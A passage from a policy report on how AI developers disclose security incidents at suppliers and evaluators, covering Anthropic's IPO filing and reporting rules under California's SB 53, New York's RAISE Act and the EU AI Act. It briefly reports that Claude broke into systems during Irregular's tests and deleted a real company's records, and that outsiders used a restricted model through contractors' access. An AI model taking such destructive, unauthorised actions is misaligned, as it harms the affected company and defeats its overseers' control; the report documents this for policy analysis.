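| Claude at Irregular, first three cases | From April 2026 | 23–24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's model at Irregular | Unknown | 29 July | Unknown | 4 August |
| Meta's model at Irregular | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Early August |
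| Gemini at Irregular | May 2026 | End of July | Unknown | 18 September |
| Fireworks | By 6 October 2026 | 6 October | 9 October (Uber), 2 November (Notion) | By 9 November |

Nine of the 32 dates are unknown. Five of those nine are when the affected people or companies heard about the incident, the date that matters most to them.

The delays arose at different stages. In the Mixpanel case, nearly all of the delay came before the vendor gave OpenAI the data, so a legal deadline for the developer alone would have saved almost no time. Anthropic's slowest step in the first Irregular cases was detection. A reporting deadline could most easily shorten delays like the roughly seven weeks between Google's discovery and publication.

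### Why investors may learn more

Anthropic plans to sell shares on Nasdaq, so it has to publish a long description of its business and risks. Buyers can sue if the description leaves out something important. The rules about what it must include exist to protect investors.

Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about $95 billion more than Mowshowitz's earlier figure. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that leases accounted for $417 billion in the October version of the filing.

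Anthropic's contracts would make it hard to leave a cloud provider it no longer trusted. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, describes minimum payments of $44.9 billion to Microsoft, $110 billion to Amazon and $114.5 billion to Google. Anthropic raised the Google figure to $121.3 billion a week later. It owes the money whether or not it uses the computers, and it can end these agreements only if the provider seriously violates the contract and fails to put things right. Meta, by contrast, could stop work with Mercor as soon as it heard of the breach there.

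The deal with SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI, is easier to end, but only from early 2027. Payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month, roughly two and a half times the sum in the earlier deal. Replacing that capacity quickly would be expensive. Anthropic told investors that computing it had rented at short notice cost $5 billion in the third quarter, considerably more than it would have under a long contract, and gave this as a main reason for its $567 million operating loss.

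The filing also shows that some of Anthropic's suppliers are its shareholders, lenders and distributors. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion in further financing, which becomes available as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Amazon's stake is capped at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, unless the investor waives its own limit. The cloud providers also sell Claude to their own customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, compared with 11% in 2023. A dispute with a provider could therefore hurt Anthropic's sales as well as its research.

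Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, notes that Anthropic blacked out chip prices and the revenue targets behind Google's financing. The company did so under a rule that allows companies to omit confidential details if they are not material, meaning important to investors. The contract types Rijo lists include two office leases but no agreement with a data supplier or an evaluator, because importance is measured in money. A data supplier that costs a few hundred million dollars a year is minor to shareholders, even if it holds the developer's training instructions.

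The rules on related parties have a similar gap. Companies must generally disclose dealings above $120,000 in which a director, an executive, a large voting shareholder or a close relative of one of them has a material interest. A developer might therefore have to disclose an executive's stake in a data start-up, but it would not have to disclose a researcher's, even though researchers place many of the orders.

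Investors can also get safety news early. In the 2 November filing, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's reviews came out three days later. METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold.

After the listing, Anthropic will have to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material, even if the incident happened on a supplier's systems. Whether the Mythos access would have qualified is debatable. PitchBook's *神话*, a research note for investors, treats control over who can use a model as a new basis of competition, which suggests some shareholders would have cared. But Google's parent company is already listed, and the public still learned about Gemini from a newspaper. A break-in at three outside companies can be serious for them but too small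 to matter to shareholders of a company that size.

### Three sets of rules and one test

California, New York and the European Union have laws for developers of the most capable models. The last row of the table shows how each law applies to the Mythos case, in which outsiders used a restricted model through contractors' access but, according to Anthropic, did not take the model's weights.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
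|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Suppliers' security | Only within the developer's published plan for protecting unreleased weights | Much as in California | Developer must protect the model and the hardware it runs on |
| Outside evaluators | Developer must disclose their role but need not use any | Much as in California | Code expects them, with exceptions |
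| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Contractors who report wrongdoing | Not covered | Not covered by the Act, but perhaps by general labour law | Covered by a separate directive |
| Was the Mythos access reportable? | No | Probably not, even if the Act had been in force | Arguable under the code, unlikely under the Act alone |

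#### California

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 calculations, though most of its duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. These large developers must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased model weights from insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum standard for either, so a developer with weak protections could comply by describing them honestly and following its own description.

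Developers must also publish a report when they deploy a new model, and the report must state how much outside evaluators were involved. Giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. Thousands of raters could therefore use a model for months before the developer had to publish the report.

A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Unauthorised access to weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The other kinds of incident are harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Discord group didn't take weights, and nobody is known to have been injured, so Anthropic had no duty to report what the group did.

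Even if the group had copied every weight of Mythos Preview, Anthropic probably would not have had to report the theft until someone was hurt. The 24-hour rule doesn't change this, because it applies only to events that already meet the definition. The break-ins during Irregular's tests probably fall outside the definition too, since they damaged data but didn't hurt anyone.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis of the bill, lists the changes that legislators made to answer opponents. They limited some types of incident to those that cause actual harm, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earns $1 million about every eight minutes. Anthropic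 supported the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it or demanded changes.

Other parts of the law may be more useful. Large developers must regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally, every three months by default. They also may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though honest and reasonable mistakes are exempt. That exemption could cover Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which overlooked contractor platforms that ran without bioweapon filters, since nothing public suggests that Anthropic left them out on purpose.

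If a developer removes trade secrets from a document the law requires it to publish, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. This is close to what METR negotiated with Anthropic, but the rule doesn't cover an evaluator's separate report.

The state will also publish little about these incidents. The codified text on Counsel Stack exempts individual reports from public-records requests and, starting in January 2027, requires an annual summary without names. If developers reported only what the law requires, the first summary could leave out every incident in the table of delays.

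#### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final version on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final version adopts some of California's key definitions but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that the deadline also applies when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Hochul had proposed allowing 15 days and requiring a report only once the incident was certain.

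This helps with vendor incidents, because a developer often hears a vague warning from a supplier weeks before it has proof. But the shorter deadline applies only to reportable events. If New York requires death or injury, as California does, the Mythos access would not be reportable there either.

New York's regulator may be able to do more than California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to make and enforce rules under the Act. The department already requires banks and insurers to set security standards for their vendors. It could try to require something similar of AI developers, although they might argue in court that the Act doesn't authorize this. Victims can't sue under the Act, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, so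 they would depend on the state to enforce it.

#### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that includes the leading models. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. This last duty still applies when a developer rents the data centre from another company. Developers must also report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

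The code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out the Act's requirements in more detail. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Signatories promise to state which kinds of attackers their security should stop, and to run background checks on contractors who could reach unreleased weights. They also promise to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

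The code's deadlines for a first report are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as stolen weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. One could argue that the Mythos case belongs in the five-day category, since contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key and the model was restricted because of its hacking ability. But the Act defines a serious incident by its harm to people, infrastructure, legal rights, property or the environment, and no such harm is known. It might also matter whether Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on the European market. Claude's break-ins during Irregular's tests are a stronger case for reporting, since the model deleted a real company's records.

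### Contractors who report a problem

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*. They would not protect a rater who lost the job after reporting that a chatbot on the work platform answers questions about biological weapons. Covered employees can sue over retaliation and recover their legal costs, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025). Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates.

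The rater could still write to the Office of Emergency Services, which accepts reports from the public. But the law requires the office to review developers' reports, while letting it choose whether to review those from the public, who are less able to prove what they saw.

New York's original bill aimed to protect staff who report risks, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final Act has no such section. The state's general labour law does protect many independent contractors who report lawbreaking or a specific danger to public safety. This protection is strongest against the firm that hired them, but a rater's contract is usually with a supplier, not the developer.

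European law is much broader. The EU's whistleblower directive covers self-employed people and anyone working under the direction of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. The directive would be harder to use against an American supplier that drops an American rater.

Two other American laws give whistleblowers limited protection. A 2016 federal law protects people, including contractors, from trade-secret claims when they report suspected lawbreaking to an official in confidence. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of a public company's contractors when they report fraud against shareholders. After Anthropic's listing, a data supplier's employee might therefore be safer reporting that Anthropic had misled investors about a breach than reporting the breach itself.

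### Mandatory audits

No California or New York law yet requires a frontier developer to undergo an independent safety audit. CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries want to require such audits, but lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. California had previously dropped its 2030 audit requirement, and outside review of safety plans was one of the original aims of New York's bill.

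If the law required audits, a developer could no longer leave after a bad report, as it can under a voluntary scheme. This would not make the auditor independent, as Gujarat's compulsory audits showed. The law would also have to set security rules for auditors. If it took effect quickly, there could be too few competent evaluators, which would favour large consultancies that already do other business with developers.

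### The case against telling more

Public lists of suppliers would help thieves, who could target the firm that appears on every list to get several developers' training methods. Keeping the lists secret offers only modest protection, though, because suppliers advertise their famous customers and workers talk. Mercor's hackers, for example, didn't need a published list. Publishing a detailed account of a flaw before everyone has fixed it is more dangerous. That is a good reason to delay publication by a few weeks, but not to withhold a warning from the people affected.

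Anthropic cited trade secrets for most of its refusals to disclose information to Stanford's researchers. This argument is strong for instructions and orders, weaker for supplier names, and weaker still for pay, because a competitor learns very little from hearing that raters in one country earn $20 an hour. Anthropic also argued, correctly, that naming the sources of licensed data doesn't necessarily make development more responsible. But without names, outsiders can't tell whether two rival developers depend on the same weak supplier.

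Reporting also takes work, and Wiley points out that New York has added another standard to an already varied set of state rules. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule. IBM's score of 95 out of 100 in Stanford's index shows that fuller disclosure is possible. But IBM does not compete at the frontier and uses its openness as a selling point, so the same disclosures would harm Anthropic or OpenAI more.

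Confidential reporting to a regulator meets most of these objections. In aviation's well-tested version, NASA has since 1976 collected pilots' reports of their own mistakes, removed the names and published the lessons. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. A developer that fears lawsuits would be more willing to describe a supplier's failure if it had similar protections.

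For this to work, the definition of an incident would have to change. A developer could have 72 hours to tell the regulator about any theft of weights, any unauthorised use of a restricted model, and any serious failure at a third party that holds its secrets or tests its models. Suppliers would need the same deadline for telling the developer, or the delay would occur there instead, as it did at Mixpanel. Judging by the known cases, the four developers together would have filed perhaps ten reports in the past year. The regulator could publish a short account of each after 90 days, naming the supplier unless the flaw was still unfixed.

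The regulator's files would then become a target, because they would show where every leading developer is weak. The regulator could reduce that danger by not asking for training instructions or network diagrams, and by deleting technical details once the supplier had fixed the problem.
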